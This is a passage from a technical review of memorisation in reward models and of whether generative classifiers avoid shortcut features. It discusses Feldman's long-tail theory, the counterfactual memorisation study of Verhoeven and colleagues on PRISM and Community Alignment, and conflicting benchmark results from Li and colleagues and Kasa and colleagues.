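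The benefit of memorising an example depends on how rare its type is. In a dataset of $n$ examples, a type that makes up about $1/n$ of all data typically appears about once, and memorising that example lowers the error rate by roughly $1/n$. A far rarer type can also appear once by chance, but memorising it gains almost nothing because the type will hardly ever come up again. The algorithm can't tell from a single example which of the two cases it has, so it has to memorise both to get the benefit of the first.

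Feldman calculates how much error not memorising adds for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, where the $i$-th most common type has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. Each of these that the algorithm fails to fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its expected error, where $n$ is the number of examples. An algorithm that fits them badly has an error about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

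The argument extends to wrong labels. When an example is the only one of its type and its label is more likely right than wrong, memorising the label is the best choice, although some labels memorised this way will be wrong. When the dataset contains many similar examples, they reveal the correct label, and memorising a wrong one can do harm. In Feldman's model, failing to fit an example does less harm when its label is less trustworthy.

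Zheng and Jiang tested this theory on language tasks in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), and a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites their results as support. According to the survey, memorising errors may also make a model worse when the noise rate is high. Preference data plausibly have a long tail of unusual requests and users who want unusual answers, but their labels are noisy because sensible raters can choose different responses. Feldman's argument is therefore a reason to expect some useful memorisation in a reward model, but it doesn't establish how much.

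### Counterfactual memorisation

Feldman also gives a definition that researchers can apply to a single example. It compares a model that trained on the example with one that trained on the same data without it. For a preference pair, Verhoeven and colleagues write this counterfactual memorisation as

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

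Here $p(y_c \succ y_r)$ is the probability the reward model assigns to the rater's choice, and each average is over models trained on different subsets of the data.

In the ocean pair, the rater preferred "Dolphin and shark." to the longer answer. Suppose that models trained on this pair give the short answer an average probability of 0.95, and models not trained on it give 0.35, perhaps because they have learned to favour longer responses. The counterfactual memorisation is then $0.95 - 0.35 = 0.60$.

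The difference alone doesn't show how well the models judge a pair. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 has the same difference, 0.05, as a pair with 0.25 and 0.20, though the models judge the first pair well and the second badly. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analyse the two averages separately. This section calls them the trained-on probability and the held-out probability.

### Twenty-five training runs

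Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets of conversations in which the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs by about 1,400 users from 38 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, users rated up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The winning model then wrote both responses in every later turn. From Community Alignment, they took the 137,000 pairs in English conversations by about 770 users in India and the United States. A single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all four responses at each turn, and users marked only their favourite.

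Every reward model started from Llama-3.2-1B. Each trained for one pass on the chosen responses, to learn the chat format, and then for three passes with the Bradley-Terry loss. Training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, here 22.5 million, or 2% of the total.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes to study memorisation, although validation accuracy peaked after one. It fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment by the end of training. Developers usually stop after one pass, so their reward models probably memorise less. However, the study's use of LoRA should have reduced memorisation, since most of the earlier work that the paper reviews finds that LoRA memorises less than training all the weights.

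Each dataset has 25 training subsets, with a separate reward model trained on each. Every pair is in 20 of the subsets and missing from 5, so one average covers the 20 models trained on the pair and the other covers the 5 trained without it. Each subset includes either all of a user's pairs or none of them, so that a model can't learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other choices.

Because of this precaution, the study measures the effect of training on all of a user's pairs rather than on one pair. An average user supplies about 41 pairs in PRISM and 178 in Community Alignment, and pairs from the same turn can share a response. Verhoeven and colleagues think this distinction matters little, because their memorisation values vary much more within users than between them.

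### Finding out which pairs the models memorise

Most pairs had a high probability both when trained on and when held out, and few had high counterfactual memorisation. To find out what the highly memorised pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features obtained from standard text-analysis tools and language models. The features cover 28 emotions, 23 types of dialogue act, 16 behaviours such as complying or adding a disclaimer, 9 measures of length and complexity, 4 of politeness, 3 of sycophancy, and 1 of how human the model makes itself sound. For each pair, they calculated the difference in these features between the chosen and rejected responses. They also included the information the datasets record about the users and responses.

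They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's probabilities and memorisation from this list, and tested it on a fifth of the pairs. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions account for.

| Predicted quantity | $R^2$, PRISM | $R^2$, Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-on probability | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Held-out probability | 0.52 | 0.38 |
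| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The features thus explain a good part of the reward models' performance, but most of the variation in memorisation itself remains unexplained.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, split each prediction into contributions from individual features. Suppose the network predicts 0.75 on average but 0.60 for one pair. The contributions for that pair add up to −0.15, of which the short chosen response might account for −0.10 and the model that wrote it for −0.05. Averaging the size of the contributions over all pairs shows how much each group of features matters. The values below are on the network's own scale, so they are only useful for comparison.

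| Group of features | PRISM: trained-on | PRISM: held-out | PRISM: memorisation | Community: trained-on | Community: held-out | Community: memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
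| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

### Pairs with a clear winner

User margin (how much better the rater said the chosen response was) matters far more for training pairs than for held-out pairs. In PRISM, the probability for training pairs rises steadily with user margin, while the probability for held-out pairs barely changes except at the extremes. The reward models therefore memorise the pairs on which the rater had the strongest opinion.

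Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation. In their view, an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only close calls, such as responses that differ subtly or deal with controversial topics.

Feldman's argument does not clearly support that ideal. If a user scores two responses 52 and 50 out of 100, the label could easily have been reversed on another day, so memorising it is of little use. A label based on scores of 90 and 20 is much more reliable, and memorising it would make sense if the pair were also of an unusual type. The worrying part of the result is the nearly flat held-out probability. The models should have been able to learn something from pairs where the user clearly preferred one response, but they apparently learned little that helped them recognise other clear cases.

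The evidence for that flatness isn't entirely consistent. For PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues also measured how well each group of features predicts on its own. User margin alone had an $R^2$ of 0.36 for the trained-on probability and 0.30 for the held-out one, a much smaller difference than the Shapley values suggest.

### What the loss would predict

The paper suggests that the models memorise pairs on which they already perform well because widening the score margin on those pairs is a safe way to lower the total Bradley-Terry loss.

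The gradient of the loss seems to point the other way. If $s$ is the score margin, the strength with which a pair pulls on the model is

$$w = 1 - \sigma(s) = \sigma(-s)$$

This weight is 0.5 at a score margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no influence on training. Widening the margin from 2 to 3 lowers the loss by only 0.08, compared with 0.38 for widening it from 0 to 1.

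Another difficulty is that, by definition, counterfactual memorisation can't be highest for pairs the models would have judged well without training on them. If the held-out probability is 0.90, training on the pair can raise it by at most 0.10.

But the model's score margin need not match the rater's user margin. If held-out pairs with large user margins get about the same score margins as other pairs, they also start training with about the same weight. Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, there is then no reason to expect the model to memorise them more or less than the rest.

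For PRISM, however, the loss was not plain. It included the user margin $m$ in the way that Llama 2's did, which changes the weight to

$$w = \sigma(m-s)$$

Verhoeven and colleagues split the pairs into four equal groups by user margin and set $m$ to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the clearest quarter got $m = 1$, which raises their weight at every score margin.

| Score margin $s$ | Weight with $m = 0$ | Weight with $m = 1$ | Ratio |
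|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 2.6 |

Suppose training leaves a pair with $m = 0$ at a score margin of 1, where its trained-on probability is 0.73. A pair with $m = 1$ reaches the same weight only at a score margin of 2, where the probability is 0.88. The term has added 0.15 to the trained-on probability, none of which needs to carry over to held-out pairs. The study found this pattern in PRISM, so at least part of the result may come from the extra term.

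The formula in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the user margin, which would have the opposite effect. The formula can't be correct as printed, because it uses the chosen response's score twice and the two scores cancel. Subtraction is much more likely, because Verhoeven and colleagues say that their values for $m$ match those of Llama 2, which subtracts the margin. They also trained with the software library TRL, whose guide to reward modelling, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, refers to the Llama 2 paper for the term. The Llama 2 team had reported that the term helps on pairs that are easy to separate and hurts on similar ones.

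The extra loss term can't explain the result for Community Alignment, which has no ratings from which to compute it. User margin is the strongest predictor of memorisation there too, so the term is at most part of the explanation.

The two results differ slightly, though, because "user margin" means something different in Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated it from cases where several users judged the same responses, so it measures agreement between users rather than the strength of one user's opinion. If ten users split evenly over a pair, the training data contain the same two responses with opposite labels. Whatever probability the model gives to one response, its average probability of matching the users' choices is 0.5. If nine of the ten agree, a model that gives their choice a probability of 0.9 has an average of 0.82.

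Agreement between users therefore raises the trained-on probability under any loss. It should also raise the held-out probability, because holding out one user leaves most of the other users' judgements in the training data. Agreement therefore helps to explain why the models fit contested pairs badly, but not why user margin matters less for held-out pairs.

Retraining on PRISM without the margin term would show how much of the effect there comes from the loss. Verhoeven and colleagues did not report such a run, but they say the role of the Bradley-Terry objective should be a priority for further study.

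### Which model wrote the response

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models were not given this information, so they must have picked it up from the style of the text.

The reward models consistently scored responses from some language models higher than those from others, and their ranking of the language models agreed closely with the users' ranking (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.85). They performed worse on pairs in which the user had rejected a response from a generally popular model. The drop was moderate for pairs in the training data and much larger for held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the reward models learned to associate each language model's style with quality and memorised the exceptions.

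The correlation with model identity doesn't by itself show that the reward models rely on style, because answer quality could explain part of it. Better language models write better answers, so a reward model that judged quality perfectly would also tend to favour them. It would also do worse when a user preferred a weaker model's answer, because some of those choices reflect taste or mistakes.

Two other findings make reliance on style more plausible. When the same model had written both responses, the reward models fitted even the training pairs substantially worse, which suggests that they had relied heavily on differences between the models that wrote the responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also found biases towards model-specific styles in five high-quality reward models, so the problem isn't confined to small models trained for an experiment. The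 paper measured biases rather than memorisation, and also found persistent problems with length and sycophancy.

### Which users the researchers recruited

In Community Alignment, which has only one response model, the user's background was the second most important group of features. Most of its effect came from users with no education beyond secondary school. The reward models were much less accurate on held-out pairs from these users.

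Verhoeven and colleagues looked for a cause and found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics these users discussed. The clearest difference was that almost all of them had joined the study in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had added to reach more people with less formal education. The researchers conclude that the models memorise a trait of these users, which the models can infer only from the prompts and choices.

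This is a weaker example of a dataset artefact than model identity. Recruitment wave and education overlap almost completely, so an accident of recruitment can't be separated from a real difference in what people want using this data. If the difference is real, memorising these pairs could be useful in Feldman's sense, because they come from a minority whose preferences can't be learned from the rest of the data.

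But each training subset contains most of the users in this group. If these users shared a distinctive taste, the models could have learned it from those in the subset and applied it to those held out. The models' poor performance on held-out members suggests that the users in this group differ from one another, or that their choices are less consistent.

### Length, compliance and the exceptions

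Length and complexity matter more for held-out pairs than for training pairs, while user margin matters more for training pairs. The models tend to judge a PRISM pair correctly even without having seen it if the chosen response is the longer one, but tend to need training on the pair if the chosen response is shorter. The ocean pair, with values of 0.35 and 0.95, would be a typical exception.

Reward models also did well on unseen pairs in which the chosen response did what the user asked and the rejected one did not, but they had to memorise pairs in which the user preferred a refusal. In PRISM, disclaimers and comments by the model about itself also led to higher memorisation when only the chosen response contained them.

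Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralising. The models learn that longer, more compliant responses usually win, and lower the training loss further by memorising the pairs where this fails. The memorised exceptions don't help on new pairs, so the models fall back on the general rule. A policy in reinforcement learning constantly produces new responses, so the reward model scores them by that rule.

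The evidence on length comes mainly from PRISM. In Community Alignment, whether a longer chosen response makes a held-out pair easier or harder depends on whether length is measured in tokens, distinct words or sentences. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all the responses, which removes the differences in length between models. The effect of compliance is in the same direction in both datasets, but refusals are very rare in Community Alignment.

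Sycophancy matters much less, and for one kind of sycophancy the result contradicts the usual worry that reward models over-reward it. The models did worse on held-out pairs when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing of an issue without question. They had to memorise that users sometimes like this, and on held-out pairs they rewarded it too little, if anything.

Models can memorise exceptions without relying on a shortcut. In about 1% of PRISM pairs, only one of the two responses is in English. The models predicted poorly on pairs where held-out users preferred the non-English response, but did well on pairs of this kind that they had trained on. These pairs look like the rare cases in Feldman's argument, which a model can fit only by memorising them because the rest of the data contain little relevant information.

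Other research suggests that simple surface features can account for much of a reward model's signal. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, several earlier studies replaced the reward model in reinforcement learning with simple metrics that reward such features, often with little loss in performance.

### A second way of finding features

Verhoeven and colleagues chose the 84 features themselves and might have missed something. As a check, they also extracted features from the data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the input from that list. Ideally, each number stands for something a person can recognise.

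The autoencoder's input was the difference between Llama-3.2-1B's representations of the chosen and rejected responses, taken before reward training. The autoencoder represented each difference with 32 numbers, about four of which were active for a given pair. For each number, GPT-5 read pairs with a high value and described what they had in common. A smaller OpenAI model then labelled other pairs according to the description, and the researchers kept only descriptions whose labels matched the autoencoder's values.

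The results for PRISM mostly agree with the earlier ones. When both probabilities were high, the chosen responses were typically long, neutral and compliant. When the trained-on probability was high and the held-out probability was low, the chosen responses were brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs with medium values on both often included responses that took a side on political questions, where the better answer depends on the user's views. For Community Alignment, the features hardly distinguished the groups.

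This check is not fully independent of the memorisation map, because Verhoeven and colleagues trained the autoencoder to predict a pair's place on the map as well as to reconstruct the input. They did this to get features that were both readable and informative, after having trouble reproducing the features that earlier researchers had found with this method. They describe the results as tentative.

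### How far the results reach

Because a 1B model is small for a reward model, Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. They used ten training subsets instead of 25, and each pair appeared in eight of the ten. The larger model memorised slightly more and generalised little better, and its values for individual pairs correlated strongly with those of the 1B model. The same four groups of features best predicted memorisation: model identity, user margin, complexity, and compliance with similar behaviours. They draw no conclusions about models above 10B.

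The paper acknowledges other limits to its main results. Five held-out runs per pair give a noisy estimate of the held-out probability, which makes the memorisation value noisy too. This may be one reason the features predict memorisation less well than they predict the trained-on probability. The results are also associations. Showing that length causes a reward model to get a pair wrong would require changing only the length, or only the model's internal representation of it.

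The study's largest limitation for comparing training objectives is that all its reward models are discriminative, so it has no control group. The paper describes its finding as memorisation "induced by" discriminative training, but a generative reward model with the same starting model and the same 25 subsets might memorise the same pairs. Many of the study's suggested causes, including the 21 writing styles, the recruitment waves and the users' frequent preference for longer answers, are in the data and would be present with any objective.

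The loss is only a weak reason to expect discriminative and generative reward models to differ in what they memorise. The label-token and Bradley-Terry losses are nearly the same function, so each pair's weight shrinks in the same way under both, and developers can add label smoothing to either. A model that writes critiques could differ more, because it must also learn to produce text that leads to the verdict.

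No published study appears to have measured counterfactual memorisation in a generative reward model. Verhoeven and colleagues knew of no earlier work on memorisation in any reward model, and they suggest studying models trained with DPO next.

### Evidence from generative text classifiers

The nearest substitute comes from research on privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's output to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. The attack works better the more differently the model behaves on examples it trained on, so the attack's success is a rough measure of memorisation. *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* (Makroo, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared such attacks on discriminative and generative text classifiers across nine datasets.

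Makroo and colleagues use "generative" in the statistical sense. In one common design, a fully generative classifier is given a label and predicts the text token by token. To classify a new text, it runs once for each possible label and picks the label with the highest joint probability. In their tests, fully generative classifiers were consistently the most vulnerable to the attacks, especially when the attacker could see the joint scores.

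Their theory gives a reason. Let $P$ be the joint distribution of text $X$ and label $Y$ that the attacked model has learned, and $Q$ the distribution learned by a comparison model from other data of the same kind. The attacker's advantage can't exceed the total variation distance between them, a measure of how well any test could tell the two distributions apart. That distance has an upper bound with two parts:

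$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{XY},Q_{XY}) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_X,Q_X) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{Y\mid X=x},Q_{Y\mid X=x})$$

The first part comes from what the model has learned about the texts, and the second from what it has learned about the label of a given text. A discriminative classifier doesn't model the texts, so only the second part applies to it.

In a small experiment with artificial data, Makroo and colleagues compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with linear discriminant analysis, which is generative. The generative model leaked more than logistic regression in almost every setting when the attacker saw its joint score. When the attacker saw only the label probabilities, logistic regression leaked less than the generative model if the two classes were hard to separate, but as much or more if they were far apart.

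Label-token reward models are closer to the second case, because their users see only the probability of the verdict. Makroo and colleagues also tested "pseudo-generative" classifiers, in which the label comes after the text. With larger training sets, these were a safer choice than fully generative classifiers. The high leakage of fully generative classifiers is therefore weak evidence that label-token reward models memorise more than discriminative ones.

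It is more relevant to designs that also learn to write responses, such as GRAM in its first training stage, or the verifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained to produce correct solutions. These may well retain more of their training text. But counterfactual memorisation in a reward model concerns the rater's preference, and a model can memorise a response without memorising whether the rater preferred it.

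## Whether generative objectives avoid shortcuts

Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models learned rules such as "longer answers win" and then memorised the exceptions. Some researchers think a generative objective can prevent this. They study classifiers that are generative in the older, statistical sense, meaning that they learn what the inputs of each class look like. The evidence comes mostly from photographs, medical slides and online comments rather than preference pairs, and the two main papers reach opposite conclusions.

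Both papers look for shortcuts by measuring worst-group accuracy. They sort the test examples into groups by label and shortcut feature, compute the accuracy in each group and report the lowest. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, contains very few blond men, so a model can learn to treat "man" as a sign of "not blond". That model will be wrong about blond men, but there are so few of them that the errors barely lower its overall accuracy.

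### Why modelling the input might help

Here $x$ is again a classifier's input and $y$ its label. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$ rather than $p(y \mid x)$ and gets its prediction from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

It picks the class under which the input is most probable, after allowing for how common each class is.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that this changes what the model has to learn. A discriminative classifier can use the shortcut to classify most examples confidently. Those examples then have almost no influence on training, so the model gets little further signal to learn the core feature, the one that determines the label. Most of the remaining loss comes from the minority of examples where the shortcut fails, which the model can memorise. A generative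 classifier has to learn more than the shortcut, because its loss depends on every part of the input. For example, a generative model of blond people that had learned only their gender would still predict the pixels of their hair badly.

The comparison between the two kinds of classifier is older than this argument. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative method that treats the features as independent within each class. For features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and labels T and F, naive Bayes decides by the sign of

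$$\log\frac{p(\mathrm{T})}{p(\mathrm{F})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid \mathrm{T})}{p(x_i\mid \mathrm{F})}$$

Naive Bayes estimates each feature's weight separately, while logistic regression adjusts all its weights together to predict the labels. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well, because it finds the best linear classifier and naive Bayes is also linear. But naive Bayes may need far fewer examples to approach the accuracy it would reach with unlimited data. Ng and Jordan show that, under certain conditions, the number it needs grows with $\log n$ rather than $n$, where $n$ is the number of features. On most of their 15 datasets, naive Bayes was more accurate with few examples, and logistic regression caught up as the training set grew.

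Their result concerns the speed of learning and does not mention shortcuts, which a fast learner might also pick up sooner.

### Five benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested the idea on four image datasets and one text dataset. In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut to the type of bird. Camelyon17 has tissue slides from several hospitals, one of which is held out for testing, and FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as Muslims or women.

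The image classifiers are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they add random noise to it many times, remove the noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. The text classifiers are small language models trained with the label as the first token. They choose the label that makes the text most probable. The table compares these models with ordinary discriminative ones. "Hard" means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it means accuracy on images from the new hospital. All figures are percentages.

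| Dataset | Discriminative, overall | Discriminative, hard | Generative, overall | Generative, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative models performed best on every hard test, and their training required no information about the shortcut. The size of the gain is less certain. On CelebA, a discriminative model trained with equal sampling of both classes reached 68.9% worst-group accuracy, nearly matching the generative model, and had a higher overall accuracy of 94.1%. On Waterbirds, the diffusion model worked on images compressed by a pretrained network. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression fitted to the training images, worst-group accuracy fell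 from 79.4% to 61.7%, though the same change helped on Camelyon17.

The image models also differ in architecture and size. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, and the smallest discriminative network has 26 million. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

They checked the mechanism on CivilComments by measuring the gradient, which shows how strongly each example influences the model's updates. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, while the gradient from minority examples started high and later decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had about equal gradients throughout training. This fits the argument, but a steady gradient only shows that the model is still learning something about the text, which may have nothing to do with toxicity.

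### What a Gaussian model does with a shortcut

An artificial dataset illustrates the mechanism. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$, so it separates the classes almost perfectly. The shortcut feature equals $yB$ in 90% of examples and $-yB$ in the rest, where $B$ sets its size. More than a thousand other features are pure noise.

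Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a normal distribution to each class and assumes both have the same covariance. The two methods had similar overall accuracy, but LDA did about as well on the minority as on the majority. It put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands.

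LDA can ignore the shortcut because the core feature varies much less within each class. When the features are independent within each class and data are plentiful, LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance. For the core feature, that is $2/0.15^2 \approx 89$. With $B = 1$, the shortcut has class means of $\pm 0.8$ and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is $1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$, about a twentieth of the core feature's.

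With $\sigma = 0.6$, the core weight falls to 5.6, barely more than the shortcut's. LDA would then misclassify about 37% of the minority examples. Li and colleagues found that LDA did worse than logistic regression at this setting, both on the minority examples and overall. They conclude that generative classifiers give more weight to features that predict the label consistently, which protects against a shortcut only if the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut.

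Even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut a little. A feature that matches the label 90% of the time adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the log-odds, and at $\sigma = 0.6$ this classifier still gets about 16% of the minority wrong. LDA gives the shortcut twice that weight, 4.4, because it fits a Gaussian to each class even though the feature takes only two values. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both objectives produce the same $p(y \mid x)$, and so the same reliance on the shortcut. Any difference between them comes from limited data or from a model that can't represent the true distribution.

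### Matched networks with the opposite result

In the Amazon workshop paper *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object to the choice of LDA and logistic regression. LDA has an exact solution, while logistic regression finds its weights step by step, so a difference in their results could come from either the objective or the method of estimation. They trained two neural networks by gradient descent instead. The discriminative one has 17,410 parameters. The generative one, a network called MADE that predicts each feature from the class and the preceding features, has 18,440. Both have two hidden layers of 128 units and use the same optimiser, batch size and stopping rule.

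The data again contain a core feature, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and noise. The generative network did worse than the discriminative network on the minority group at every data size. As the number of noise features rose, the generative network's accuracy fell to near chance, while the discriminative network's fell only a little. A second pair, both small transformers, showed the same pattern.

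Kasa and colleagues explain this by reversing the earlier argument. Because a generative model models the whole input, it learns the shortcut as part of what each class looks like. It then assigns a low probability under the true class to an example that lacks the usual cue. A discriminative model can ignore any feature that isn't needed to tell the classes apart.

A noise feature has the same distribution in both classes, so it cancels out in a perfect generative model. In a fitted model, the estimated distributions for the two classes differ slightly, so each noise feature adds a small error to the log-odds. If 64 noise features each add an error of 0.5 with a random sign, the total error is typically about 4, more than the 2.2 that the shortcut contributes.

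MADE may not have learned the data well, though. Its accuracy hardly changed when the core feature became more informative, whereas a generative model that fit well should have improved. The shortcut's values form two clusters within each class, but MADE and the transformer can only describe a feature with one bell curve at a time. The experiment therefore shows that a generative classifier can do worse than a discriminative one of equal size, but not that a better-fitting one would.

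### Film reviews in two styles

For a language test, Kasa and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. In the strongest setting, 90% of positive sentences were in Gen Z slang and 90% of negative ones were in mock Shakespearean English. In the test set, they assigned the styles at random.

The experiment compared BERT, a discriminative model that reads the whole text at once, with GPT-2 used as a generative classifier, with the label placed before the text. At the 90/10 ratio, both had an overall accuracy of about 0.90, but worst-group accuracy was about 0.27 for BERT and near zero for GPT-2. Accuracy collapsed only where style and sentiment conflicted, which suggests that the models used style as a shortcut. A model that was bad at Shakespearean English would have failed on both positive and negative reviews written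 in it.

The two sets of figures can't both come from the same evenly divided test set. If the styles are random, each of the four groups makes up about a quarter of the set, so a model with near-zero accuracy in one group can't exceed about 75% overall. The overall figures may come from test data that had the same correlation as the training data.

GPT-2 also had lower worst-group accuracy when style and sentiment were unrelated, so the shortcut doesn't explain some of the gap. The gap widened steadily as the correlation grew, which is better evidence of the shortcut's effect. But BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture, size and pretraining as well as in objective, and Kasa and colleagues treat the comparison only as supporting evidence.

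### Toxic comments and the position of the label

Their experiment on CivilComments includes a much closer comparison. Besides BERT and the label-first GPT-2, they trained a GPT-2 with the label after the text and another label-last model that learns by filling in masked words. The label-last GPT-2 also learns to predict the text, but it gives the label's probability in a single pass. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. Models of the first three sizes started from random weights.

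| Model | Small (3M) | Medium (30M) | Large (120M) | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Masked words, label last | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

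Two models have the same 88.6% accuracy in the first column, which is what a model would get by calling every comment non-toxic. Their F1 scores also fit this explanation, so the zeros in that column are not evidence of a shortcut.

The two GPT-2 rows share an architecture and differ mainly in the position of the label. Moving the label to the end improves worst-group accuracy by 26 points at medium size, 17 at large size and 8 with pretraining. Each figure comes from a single random seed, but accuracy improves in all three cases.

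To see why the position matters, take the harmless comment "My gay neighbour baked us a cake". The label-first model compares the probability of every word under the two labels and adds up the differences:

$$\sum_i \log\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\text{toxic})}{p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\text{non-toxic})}$$

Suppose that "gay" is three times as likely in toxic comments, which adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ to the log-odds that the comment is toxic, and that the other six words each add −0.1. The total is +0.5, so the model classifies the comment as toxic unless the higher frequency of non-toxic comments outweighs this. Its training rewards it for predicting that "gay" occurs more often in toxic comments, because it does in the data. The label-last model also learns to predict the words, but a separate part of its loss rewards it for the right label, so it can learn to give "gay" little weight when it classifies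 the comment.

Li and colleagues made almost the same comparison and got the opposite result. With one architecture, their label-first model had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, and their label-last model had 35.4%. A version trained only to predict the label scored 35.7%, so learning to predict the text as well made almost no difference when the label came last.

How each team chose its final models may account for much of this. Li and colleagues selected for class-balanced accuracy, which counts toxic and non-toxic comments equally, while Kasa and colleagues selected for weighted F1, which weights each class by its frequency. A model that never labels a comment toxic scores 50% on the first measure and 83% on the second. Selecting for weighted F1 therefore favours models that rarely label comments toxic, which do badly on toxic comments in every group.

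The label-first model of Li and colleagues seems to err in the other direction. Its overall accuracy of 79.8% is below the 88.6% that a model gets by never flagging a comment, so it must wrongly flag many harmless ones. Li and colleagues point out that, across many training runs, generative models did better in the worst group than discriminative models with the same overall accuracy. But the discriminative model trained with equal sampling of both classes came within about 3 points of the generative one in the worst group (58.1%) and kept an overall accuracy of 90.1%. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset depends heavily on how readily a model labels comments toxic, so it is a poor way to decide between the two papers.

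### Why the results differ

The domain is one obvious difference. Four of Li and colleagues' five benchmarks consist of images, and the gains on those are large. The fifth, CivilComments, is text, and it is the only benchmark on which the generative model lost much overall accuracy.

The experiments on artificial data differ mainly in the estimator and the amount of noise. Li and colleagues also varied the shortcut's size and the noise, using 32 examples and about a thousand features. High noise favoured LDA, because logistic regression could use the noise features to memorise the training examples. Kasa and colleagues' data had at most 64 noise features, so the discriminative network had fewer ways to memorise, and noise harmed the generative network instead. Noise can therefore hurt either kind of model, depending on the number of examples per feature and how well the generative model fits.

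LDA's advantage also depends on clean data. Makroo and colleagues compared LDA with logistic regression on data without a shortcut and found that LDA needed fewer examples. When they replaced a few data points with extreme values, logistic regression was usually more accurate, because the outliers distorted LDA's estimate of the covariance.

In their artificial data, both groups made the shortcut agree with the label 90% of the time, so its reliability can't explain the disagreement there. The shortcut's size can matter, because a larger $B$ lets logistic regression separate the classes with smaller weights, while LDA adjusts for the scale of each feature. In the film reviews, a change of style affects nearly every word, so a model that adds up evidence word by word can count the same cue many times.

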